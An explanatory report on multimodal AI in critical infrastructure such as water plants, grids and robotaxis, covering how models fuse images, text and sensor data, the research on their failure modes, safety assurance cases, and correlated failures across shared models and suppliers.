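# Multimodal AI in critical infrastructure: how it fails and what assurance it needs

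## What critical infrastructure, multimodal AI and assurance mean

Critical infrastructure consists of the services and installations whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power grids, waterworks, railways, hospitals and telephone networks. The engineers who run them have used statistical software and simple machine learning for many years, but multimodal models are newer. A multimodal model is an AI model that processes two or more kinds of input, or modalities, such as images, text, sound and sensor readings. Such a model could analyse a camera image of a pump, its maintenance log and its vibration readings together. Relying on the model's assessment of the pump requires assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

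Governments differ slightly on which sectors count as critical infrastructure. The main EU directive on the subject covers 11 sectors of high criticality and seven other critical sectors. *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the 11 as energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, management of IT services, public administration and space. The British government has designated 13 sectors, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and Australia's law covers 11, according to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). In the definition given in *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), the sectors share tight operating constraints, complex dependence on one another, old equipment and little tolerance for failure.

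These lists name whole sectors, which include many systems that aren't critical. A water company's payroll program belongs to the water sector, but water still reaches customers if the program crashes. Looking inside one plant helps show which systems are critical.

### Operational technology and business IT in a water plant

Suppose a plant draws water from a river. A sensor measures how cloudy the water is. A small industrial computer reads the sensor and sets the speed of a pump, which adds a chemical that makes the dirt clump together and sink. Operators watch the readings on screens and step in when something looks wrong. All of this equipment is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The same company also runs e-mail, billing and payroll on ordinary business IT. A dosing failure can send bad water to a city, which is much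 worse than the late bills caused by a billing failure. The company can also restart a billing server overnight, but the plant has to keep running.

Engineers commonly sort these machines with the Purdue Model, whose levels run from the physical equipment up to the office. Joint guidance on AI in OT from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners gives example uses of AI at each level. The water-plant column below is an illustration.

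| Level | In the water plant | Example uses of AI in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Cloudiness sensor, dosing pump, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The industrial computer that sets the pump's speed | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens for one treatment line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
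| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings for the whole plant | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, planning, e-mail | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; analysis of OT data |

The agencies write that predictive machine learning typically sits at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs) at levels 4 and 5. They advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions in OT.

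The levels still affect each other, because data moves up from the plant to the office and decisions move back down. If a model on the business network forecasts which pump will fail next, and the maintenance crew takes that pump out of service because of the forecast, the model has affected the water supply without sending a command to a controller.

### How a multimodal model works

To combine different types of input, or modalities, a multimodal model first turns each into lists of numbers called embeddings. The part of the model that does this is called an encoder, and each modality usually has its own. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into small patches and computes an embedding for each one. A text encoder does the same for words or pieces of words, and a sensor encoder might encode the last ten minutes of readings. Training tends to give inputs with related content similar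 embeddings, such as a picture of a leaking pipe and the words "leaking pipe".

In the second step the model combines the embeddings, which engineers call fusion. The crudest method puts the lists end to end and lets later layers sort them out. Many recent models use attention, a calculation of how much weight each element should give to every other, so that the word "leak" in a maintenance log can raise the weight of a dark patch in the photograph. The last step turns the combined representation into an output. With encoders E, a fusion step F and an output step D, a model with two modalities computes

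y = D(F(E₁(x₁), E₂(x₂)))

where x₁ might be the camera image, x₂ the sensor readings and y the result. In the water plant, y could be text ("the dose looks low for water this cloudy"), a classification (normal or abnormal) or an action (a new pump speed). Nobody writes down a rule for how far the camera should count against the sensor. The model picks that up from its training examples.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published enough about its cars to show the same steps in a working machine. The diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows camera, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and text prompts as inputs. A sensor fusion encoder combines the camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects along with embeddings, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). A vision-language model, which handles images and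 text, interprets the scene as a whole. Both feed a decoder, whose outputs include driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do.

The reason for having two components is speed. Waymo (2026) likens them to fast and slow thinking, with the fusion encoder supporting real-time control and the vision-language model reasoning more slowly about unusual situations. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

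A model with many sensors is not multimodal if they all supply the same kind of data. Tesla's robotaxi, for example, relied only on video cameras when Fortune (2025) described it. A system that handles sound may also include a model that receives only text. If one program transcribes a phone call and a second reads the transcript, the second has no access to sounds the transcript leaves out, such as the caller's laboured breathing.

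### Advising, supervising and controlling

How much a wrong output matters depends heavily on how it is used. An AI system advises when a person receives its output and decides what to do. It supervises when it monitors a process and raises an alarm or requests a change, while people or other equipment operate the process. It controls when its output operates the equipment without a person in between. The joint guidance has examples of each: a recommendation to plant operators at level 3, an alert about early equipment trouble at level 2, and a small model inside a level 1 controller that balances load.

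A model's role depends on how it is used. The same dosing model could suggest a pump speed, warn that the current speed is drifting out of range, or set the speed itself. An operator can catch a mistaken suggestion before it affects the pump, but when the model sets the speed, a mistake reaches the pump within seconds.

Robotaxis are the clearest case of a multimodal model in direct control. Waymo was running a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The service is critical infrastructure only in a loose sense. Official lists include transport, but if all of a city's robotaxis stopped, people could still use buses and ordinary taxis. Robotaxis are relevant here because a multimodal model steers these heavy vehicles among the public every day.

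In the electricity sector, National Grid, which runs transmission networks in the UK and parts of the United States, uses AI to help risk staff keep track of hundreds of technology projects. Its head of risk and sustainability, Jody Elliott, described this use at a London conference covered in Think Digital Partners' *National Grid turns to AI to tackle cyber risk and regulatory complexity* (2026). The AI has an advising role on the business side rather than in the control room, and nothing in Elliott's description marks it as multimodal. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical control-room assistant that searches engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout, then recommends a switching action to an operator under time pressure. This assistant would advise too, but it would count as multimodal only if it also read, say, diagrams or live measurements.

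In nuclear power, too, the supervising role exists on paper. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that began with AI for real-time monitoring of power plants, and in which participants worked through a use case and a mock safety submission.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that machine-learning devices are already cleared for clinical use in hospitals. Clearance does not, however, show whether a device reads scans together with patient records. Two hypothetical systems show how the definitions would apply. A model that reads a chest scan along with the patient's notes and blood results is multimodal, and it advises as long as a radiologist decides what goes in the report. A model that listens to an emergency call and suggests to the dispatcher that the patient's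 heart has stopped also advises, but it uses only one modality, sound. It would be multimodal if it also used live video from the caller's phone. Neither these examples nor the control-room assistant is based on a named installation. Of the four examples, only the robotaxi is a documented multimodal system in daily use.

### How widespread such systems are

Even for robotaxis, the figures are incomplete. Herger notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) repeats an estimate of roughly 4,000 cars from an October 2026 report by the news site Semafor. The firmest figure comes from a regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, whose data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling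 Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Surveys of other sectors cover AI of any kind, so a utility that summarises letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its pumps with a neural network. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, about 34% of EU companies in electricity and utilities used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies and generally under 12% in transport and storage. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* put the 2021 figure for energy and water supply at 9%. This suggests that use nearly quadrupled in four years, although the two publications may not group companies in the same way.

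Consultancies report higher figures. T&D World's *Deloitte* summarises a Deloitte survey of utilities in which 68% were piloting or deploying generative AI and 38% agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own. These figures are hard to use because they combine pilots with deployments. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* asked about particular tasks and found that 62% of utilities were using AI to forecast energy demand and 53% were using tools for predictive maintenance and equipment monitoring. Demand forecasting can run entirely on tables of numbers, so its high figure is little evidence of multimodal AI use. None of these percentages distinguishes systems that advise from systems that control.

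The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is short of the same information. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced a NIST project on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure and asked operators for information, including current and emerging uses of AI. This request suggests that no good register of these uses exists.

Some AI use is unofficial, and company surveys can easily miss it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. The operators were cautious about formally adopting the most capable AI, but interviewees at all but one of them said unsanctioned use of public chatbots was common, and one guessed that "80 or 90%" of people did it. Staff had put engineering drawings and spreadsheets into tools like ChatGPT. The interviewees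 knew of no hidden use in safety-critical work and no hidden AI agents, though senior managers may well not see everything that happens on site. The published figures cannot confirm it, but the most likely reading is that general-purpose models, many of which accept images as well as text, are already common in operators' offices and rare in their control loops.

### Assurance and the trouble with a high score

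Assurance has three parts. The claim is that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The evidence is whatever bears on that claim, such as test results, operating logs, inspections and calculations. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. A safety case sets out all three in a structured form.

Suppose the water plant wants a multimodal model to set the chemical dose from a camera over the settling tank and the cloudiness sensor. A usable claim might be that, for river water up to a stated cloudiness, the plant will never send out water above the legal limit for longer than ten minutes. The argument could be that the model chooses a suitable dose in nearly all such conditions. When it does not, the level 1 controller refuses any dose outside a fixed range, and if bad water still gets through, a separate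 meter at the outlet shuts a valve within ten minutes. The evidence would include tests of the model on storm days, tests of the controller's limits and records of how fast the valve closes. Most of this concerns equipment other than the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that assurance has to cover the whole system and its setting, because AI systems typically combine models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators.

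Suppose the supplier reports only that the model scored 99% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. The score could become evidence only after someone has stated a claim and explained why the test cases resemble the plant's own conditions. It isn't a claim, because it doesn't specify the plant or a limit on harm, and it includes no reasoning that would make it an argument.

A score of 99% doesn't show whether a model's errors are scattered or consecutive. A model that sets the dose once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and if the benchmark matches the plant perfectly, about 14 of them will be wrong. Scattered errors may have no effect, since the next minute's decision corrects each one, but 14 in a row during a storm could break the ten-minute limit.

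Conditions in use often differ from those in training and testing. This is known as distribution shift, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* cites clinical AI as a well-documented example. Thapa and colleagues find a similar gap in security research. Researchers often assume offline tests and transparent models, while operators run systems continuously and work with old equipment and models they cannot see inside.

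Results from real operation are stronger evidence, but they still need a supporting argument. Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. According to Tsui's slides, they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, depending on how serious a crash has to be to count. This is Waymo's own comparison, and anyone applying it to a city with much more snow, for example, would have to explain why it should still hold. Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune that statistical comparisons between companies' cars are impossible because comparable safety metrics do not exist.

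In techpartner.news' *State of AI Report*, Melbourne Water's representative Bakewell explained that it puts AI through careful review and testing, cybersecurity checks, staff training and change management before deployment. These steps can produce plenty of evidence, but how much assurance they provide depends on whether anyone has first written down what the system must never do to the water.

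## How errors arise when a model combines images, text and sensor readings

A multimodal model can give a wrong answer even when every input is correct, because combining the inputs can introduce errors. How these errors arise depends partly on how early in its calculation the model combines the inputs. The best evidence comes from tests of vision-language models, so it applies directly to an assistant that reads photographs and logs, but only by analogy to one that also takes in raw pressure or vibration data.

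### Early, late and attention-based fusion

Early fusion joins the inputs before the model has interpreted any of them separately. In the simplest version, the pixels of a camera image (x₁) and the last minute of pressure readings (x₂) form one long list, and a single network computes y = f([x₁, x₂]). The network can learn patterns that span both inputs, such as a vibration that matters only when the image shows an open valve. But a bad value in one input can affect every later step. Timing errors do similar damage, because if the image is ten minutes older than the readings, the list combines data from two different times as if they were simultaneous.

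In late fusion, each input has its own model, which produces its own conclusion, and a rule combines the conclusions: y = g(f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂)). When both conclusions are estimates of the same quantity, a common rule weights each by the inverse of its error variance:

y = (y₁/σ₁² + y₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With late fusion, engineers can inspect the separate estimates y₁ and y₂, which makes faults easier to trace. Errors arise when the uncertainty value σ is out of date. For example, a camera with a dirty lens may keep the small σ that engineers measured when the lens was clean. Late fusion also loses faint signals that are significant only in combination. A slight stain on a pipe and a slight fall in pressure could each pass as normal, although together they suggest a leak.

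Most current vision-language models use attention. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, describe the usual arrangement: a layer after the image encoder converts its output into tokens of the same format as those for words, and a language model then processes image and word tokens as one sequence. At each step it computes a score s for every token it can draw on, and converts the scores into weights:

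wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights add up to 1, so a higher weight for one token leaves less for the rest. If a photograph, a pressure reading and a log entry had scores of 2, 1 and 3, their weights would be about 24%, 9% and 67%. Real models repeat this over many tokens and layers, so no single weight decides the answer. The formula has no term for reliability, so a log entry that repeats the wording of the operator's question could score highly even if it is a year old.

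### A missing or degraded input

A neural network doesn't stop by itself when an input fails. A black camera frame is still a valid grid of numbers, and the encoder turns it into embeddings like any other picture. If no image arrives, the language model computes an answer from the text.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, with and without the images. On questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), GPT-5 scored 81% with the images and 68% without them. On questions from the medical journal JAMA, its score fell only from 87% to 83%. Many of the questions may have been answerable from the text alone, so a small drop does not necessarily show that a model is robust.

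Damaged images pose the same problem. Lan and colleagues tested open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. When they deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about three percentage points. Some of this insensitivity is harmless, since neighbouring parts of a picture contain overlapping information.

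In the next test, the researchers took pictures that contained the object and blacked out only its pixels. Seven models still answered "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases, compared with 93% to 99% for the intact pictures. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The surroundings were often enough to produce a "yes", so a model shown a kitchen could report a kettle that wasn't there. A model might likewise report a guard rail that is missing from a pump room, though the study didn't test this.

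### When the image and the text disagree

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when text contradicts a picture. The study gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with one of three texts: a description that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, or an unrelated passage. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

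On everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 79% with no added text, 92% with correct text and 29% with false text. False text affected the best commercial models far less. GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 71%, and Claude Sonnet didn't drop at all, although the cheaper Claude Haiku fell from 50% to 26%. This matters for infrastructure because operators who want a model that runs on site or at low cost will probably look at small and open models first.

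Deng and colleagues trace the effect partly to training. Developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model already trained on huge amounts of text. If the training data contain N text-only examples and M examples with images, one term in their bound on the error for image-and-text inputs grows with N/(N + M), and N is usually much larger than M. Phi-3.5's answers also followed the text more often when the text came before the image. Telling a model to focus on the image helped only a little. Further training on 1,000 examples helped a lot, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score with false text from 29% to 71%, though its score with correct text fell from 92% to 88%.

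Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, come closest to directly comparing early and late combination. They paired each of 499 images of scenes that defy common sense with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. In one condition, the model received the image and the sentence together. In another, it first described the image without seeing the sentence, and a second call then reconciled the description with the sentence.

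| Condition, with false text unless noted | GPT-5.1 | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, no added text | 26.3% | 36.1% | 56.2% |
| Image and text together | 7.9% | 49.3% | 77.8% |
| Two calls, text present in both | 63.7% | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| Two calls, text only in the second | 84.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |

Keeping the text out of the first step helped GPT-5.1 a lot but made Kimi-K2.5 slightly worse, and Qwen3-Instruct did best when given all the inputs together. No order of combining inputs is safest for every model, so whoever installs a model has to test it in the arrangement in which it will run.

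The pictures were deliberately odd, and Gemini wrote the false sentences to be as misleading as possible. When GPT-4o wrote them for a subset of 100 odd pictures, GPT-5.1's score with image and text together rose to 68%. The 7.9% is therefore a poor guide to everyday error rates. But even on ordinary photographs, false text cut GPT-5.1's score from 64% to 39%.

The bias doesn't always favour text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) covers cases in which the supplied evidence contradicts what a model learned in training. In these cases, the models often favoured images over text, and the preference shifted with input order, dataset and model family. An engineer could correct for a constant bias towards text, but not for one that changes direction when the inputs are in a different order.

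Conflicting information can also come from within a single image. Signs, labels or objects in a scene can mislead a model, whether someone put them there to deceive it or simply failed to remove them, as with an old label on a pipe. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests this with photographs of places to which the researchers added misleading text. When asked which country a photograph showed, GPT-4o mini followed the added text in 56.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 37.7%. GPT-4o mini flagged a conflict between text and scene in only 13.9% of the altered photographs. Both models are small and fast, and larger ones may do better.

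### Right answers without the picture

A model can score well on questions about images while making little use of the images. Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66% with the pictures and 38% without them, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without pictures fell to 20%. This suggests it had been using associations between questions and familiar sets of options, possibly from copies of the questions in its training data.

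In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It beat the leading multimodal models on unseen questions from that benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

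Why doesn't training force a model to use the picture? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a short derivation. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training minimises the average of −log p(A | Q, V). The lowest loss a model can reach with the image is the entropy H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once image and question are known. Without the image the lowest loss is H(A | Q). The penalty for not using the image at all is the difference:

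H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The information an image adds once the question is known can be tiny. If 99% of the gauges in a training set of photographs are normal and the question is always the same, the uncertainty about the answer is only about 0.08 bits per photograph. A model that reads every gauge perfectly therefore gains at most 0.08 bits per photograph over one that always assumes a normal gauge. With equal numbers of normal and abnormal gauges, the possible gain is a full bit. Infrastructure data tend to be mostly normal, because well-run plants rarely produce abnormal readings. Adding more data of the same kind would not increase the average penalty for ignoring the image.

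### Descriptions of things that are not there

"Hallucination" usually refers to invented details, such as an extra valve in a description of a real photograph. Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a more basic failure, in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied and shows no uncertainty. They wrote questions about pictures in 20 categories and sent them to models without the pictures. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

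The team asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. The model named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or refused combined, and its most frequent answers included serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. If a photograph fails to upload, the model could therefore confidently report a cancer.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to what training leaves out. Training sets pair questions with the right pictures, so the loss never depends on the model's output for a blank or mismatched picture, and no example rewards declining to answer. They suggest that the model answers as if it had seen the picture most likely to accompany such a question. Photographs tend to enter datasets because they show something notable, which would explain the lean towards disease. In a plant, the most likely picture could equally be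 a gauge with a normal reading, if such pictures dominate the training set. A false "normal" is more dangerous than a false alarm, which at least prompts someone to check.

### High confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. Formally, P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value of c. Of 1,000 gauge readings that such a model reports with 95% confidence, about 50 should be wrong. Suppose the plant then moves the camera, and glare from a window makes 300 of the next 1,000 readings wrong while the reported confidence stays at 95%. A rule that sends every reading with confidence below 90% to an operator would catch none of the 300 errors.

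A model's confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs because its last layer divides a total probability of 1 among the possible answers according to their scores, without measuring how far the input is from the training data. An unfamiliar picture can still produce one score much higher than the others, which gives that answer a high probability.

Lan and colleagues measured something close to this, using the margin log p(yes) − log p(no). A margin of 2 means that the model gives "yes" about 7.4 times the probability of "no". Covering the object in question lowered the margins, but most still clearly favoured "yes". When the researchers also offered "unknown" as an answer and blacked out three quarters of the picture, none of the seven models chose it in more than 9% of cases. Under heavy visual noise, Qwen3-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-12B 78%, while the other five stayed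 between 0% and 16%. These disturbances are artificial, and a muddy lens or a new type of gauge could affect confidence differently.

Another method estimates uncertainty by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could separate questions with the right image from questions with a wrong or blank one, using 11 replies per question. The method scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The replies were often consistent but unfounded. A separate program that filtered out blank frames and then compared the image directly with the question scored between 0.88 and 0.91. However, the paper's version of this comparison did no better than chance when one chest X-ray was swapped for another. In a plant, two identical gauges on neighbouring pumps are likely to be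 just as hard to tell apart.

### Whether newer models do better

The default behaviour of newer models has improved less than their benchmark scores suggest. Asadi and colleagues found that some new versions described missing images more often than their predecessors did. Miah and colleagues tested 14 models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on about 19,000 question-image pairs. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest had a blank or wrong one. When the image was blank or wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty about 76% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so about 97% of the time.

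Those percentages are probably too high. The automatic judge checked only for signs of uncertainty, so it could record a failure when a model correctly described the wrong image. Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar judge overcounted considerably compared with human raters.

The models did much better when the prompt asked them to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, though several weaker ones barely improved. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 let through about 15% of the blank or wrong images and GPT-5.4 about 24%. So the strongest models can spot most bad images, but the default prompt doesn't get them to do it. Stronger models released since these tests may well do better, but an operator would need to measure that with mismatched images from its own site.

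Ahmed and colleagues found that larger models gave somewhat fewer unsupported answers to blank or wrong images. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45% for the 7-billion-parameter version to 28% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Retraining helped more. When they added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer, the rates for ten open models fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision handles images through separate attention layers instead of placing them in the token sequence, but this didn't prevent the failure. Its rate was 71% before retraining and 12% afterward.

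Retraining also made the models refuse some valid images. Four versions of the same model, trained identically except for their random starting point, refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. One version of another model refused 44%. A dosing assistant that refused a quarter of valid photographs would soon annoy its operators, and they might switch it off.

In one of their side experiments, the researchers retrained a model only on valid images with correct answers, and its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 96%. This matters to anyone adapting a model to a plant, because many teams would naturally train it the same way, on good, labelled photographs of the site's own equipment. Adding blank images to the training data fixed the problem for blank images but barely reduced it for wrong ones.

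### When an extra modality makes a system safer

It is tempting to assume that a system with a camera, a pressure sensor and access to the log must be safer than one with only a camera. A second input helps if its errors differ from those of the first and the model makes proper use of it. Fog can blind a camera and weaken a lidar at the same time, while radar is much less affected, so for foggy mornings the radar is the more useful addition. (How far shared errors reduce the benefit of redundancy is a matter of arithmetic that comes up again when several services use the same model.)

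There is good evidence that extra inputs can help. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, correct text removed more than half of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's errors. Gu and colleagues found that images improved the model's answers and made them less dependent on a superficial feature of the text, the order of the answer options. When they shuffled the options, GPT-5's score fell from 38% to 32% without images but rose from 66% to 71% with them.

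Even false text helped in one case. On Lai and Huang's odd pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9% from the image alone and 52% when false text was added. The prompts were worded differently, so the text may not account for all of the improvement, but a wrong description can still direct a model to the relevant part of a picture.

Miah and colleagues offer the clearest case of two checks that tended to miss different errors. To catch a wrong image from the right field, such as another patient's scan, they tested the program that compares image and question, and the model's own classification of the image. Each alone scored about 0.75 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. A trained combination of the two, with a few simpler signals, scored 0.88.

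All of these gains come from answering questions about pictures. They support the principle, but a water company can't use them to predict how much a second sensor would improve its own system. The company would have to find out when each input fails, whether those failures coincide, and whether the output changes when only the second input changes. If changing the pressure reading from 4 bar to 7 doesn't change the model's answer, the pressure sensor isn't adding any safety.

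### A gauge photograph, a pressure reading and an old log entry

Suppose an operator at the water plant asks an AI assistant whether the pressure at pump 3 is normal. The assistant has a photograph of the dial gauge, which shows a normal 4 bar. An electronic pressure sensor reports 7 bar, above the alarm limit of 6. The maintenance log contains an entry from eight months ago: "Pressure sensor on pump 3 reads high, disregard." A technician replaced the sensor soon afterwards, but nobody closed the entry. The true pressure is 7 bar, and the needle of the dial gauge is stuck.

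The assistant could make errors before it combines any inputs, because vision-language models read gauges poorly. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI's FlagEval Team, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,272 real photographs of measuring instruments. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right unit 96% of the time but the right value only 31% of the time. Later models also have difficulty with moving needles. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant and two Gemini 3 models on videos of three kinds of instrument. A model passed if its readings followed the true values closely, with an average error of at most 5% of the range. Only GPT-5.4 passed, and only on one instrument. Some models reported a constant value while the needle moved, an error that could hide a dangerous rise in pressure at a plant.

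Suppose instead that the assistant reads the photograph correctly as 4 bar. With early fusion, one network processes the image, the sensor reading and the log entry together. In its training data, dial and sensor almost always agreed, and when they didn't, a log entry about a faulty sensor usually explained why. The network therefore answers "normal". The engineers who later investigate find only this final answer, with no intermediate pressure estimate to examine.

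With late fusion, the result depends on the rule for combining the inputs. A majority vote gives "normal", because both the photograph and the log indicate normal pressure and only the sensor does not. A plain average of the 4 bar from the photograph and the 7 bar from the sensor gives 5.5 bar, just under the alarm limit. If the image model's stated error is 0.1 bar and the sensor's is 0.3 bar, inverse-variance weighting gives 4.3 bar, which looks normal. The image model's stated error may be correct, since the model has read the needle accurately, but it covers only errors in reading the dial and leaves out the chance that the dial is wrong. Late fusion does keep the two pressure readings separate, however, so an extra rule could raise an alarm whenever they differ by more than, say, 1 bar.

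A model that uses attention is likely to give the log entry a lot of weight, because the entry mentions pump 3 and pressure, as the question does. Deng and colleagues found that text influenced answers more when it was more relevant to the question, even if the text didn't help answer it. The entry's date is only a few tokens among many. The answer might also change if the software placed the log after the photograph instead of before it.

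Lai and Huang's two-step method, which protects the reading of the image from misleading text, would probably fail here. Its second step favours the image description when it is confident and contradicts the text. If the software passes the sensor value along as text, the assistant would confidently describe a needle at 4 bar and set aside the correct value of 7. An instruction to favour the sensor would work in this case but fail if the sensor broke. The three inputs alone can't show which instrument is at fault. Somebody has to add outside information, such as the date the technician replaced the sensor, or go to pump 3 and tap the gauge.

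## How shared models and suppliers make separate services fail together

A water plant might install a second AI model to check the dose that the first one chooses. This helps only when the first model is wrong and the second is right. If glare on the water misleads both, the second model won't catch the error. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness or a condition. It can also affect organisations that have no contact with each other. For example, a waterworks and a hospital in different countries can lose their AI assistants at the same time if both rent them from one supplier.

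### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers introduced a simple way to estimate the effect in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that one component, or channel, fails when the plant needs it. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of these failures has a cause that also disables the twin channel, and that the rest are the channel's own. Both channels fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons:

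P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each of two channels fails once in a thousand demands (p = 0.001) and their failures are independent (β = 0), both fail together about once in a million demands. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.0001, and coinciding independent failures add only 0.00000081. Both channels then fail together about once in ten thousand demands, a hundred times as often, although each is as reliable as before.

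| β | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A third channel is worth a great deal when failures are independent and almost nothing when β is 0.1. Halving β, by contrast, roughly halves the risk. (The simple model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, which is somewhat pessimistic for three or more.)

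Engineers can estimate β for pumps and relays from failure records. AI models have not been used in infrastructure long enough to have similar records, so the nearest substitute is to give many models the same test questions and see whether they fail on the same ones.

### What separate services can share

A waterworks, a hospital and a railway might buy AI assistants from three different vendors that all adapted the same base model. If that model reads a certain type of gauge badly, all three assistants probably do too. Even if the base models differ, their developers may have trained them on the same collection of photographs. The three systems may also run in the same cloud region, receive updates through the same channel on the same night, or search the same document store. If a pump manufacturer publishes a manual with the wrong pressure limit, every assistant that looks up the manual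 can repeat the error.

Thapa and colleagues count all of these as parts of the AI supply chain, along with labelling, hardware and the software libraries that connect a model to other programs. They warn that an attacker who compromises one part can expose organisations that are otherwise independent. Failures of this kind differ from a cascade, in which one service fails because it depends on another. A shared part can make the waterworks and the hospital fail together even if the hospital has its own well.

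### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

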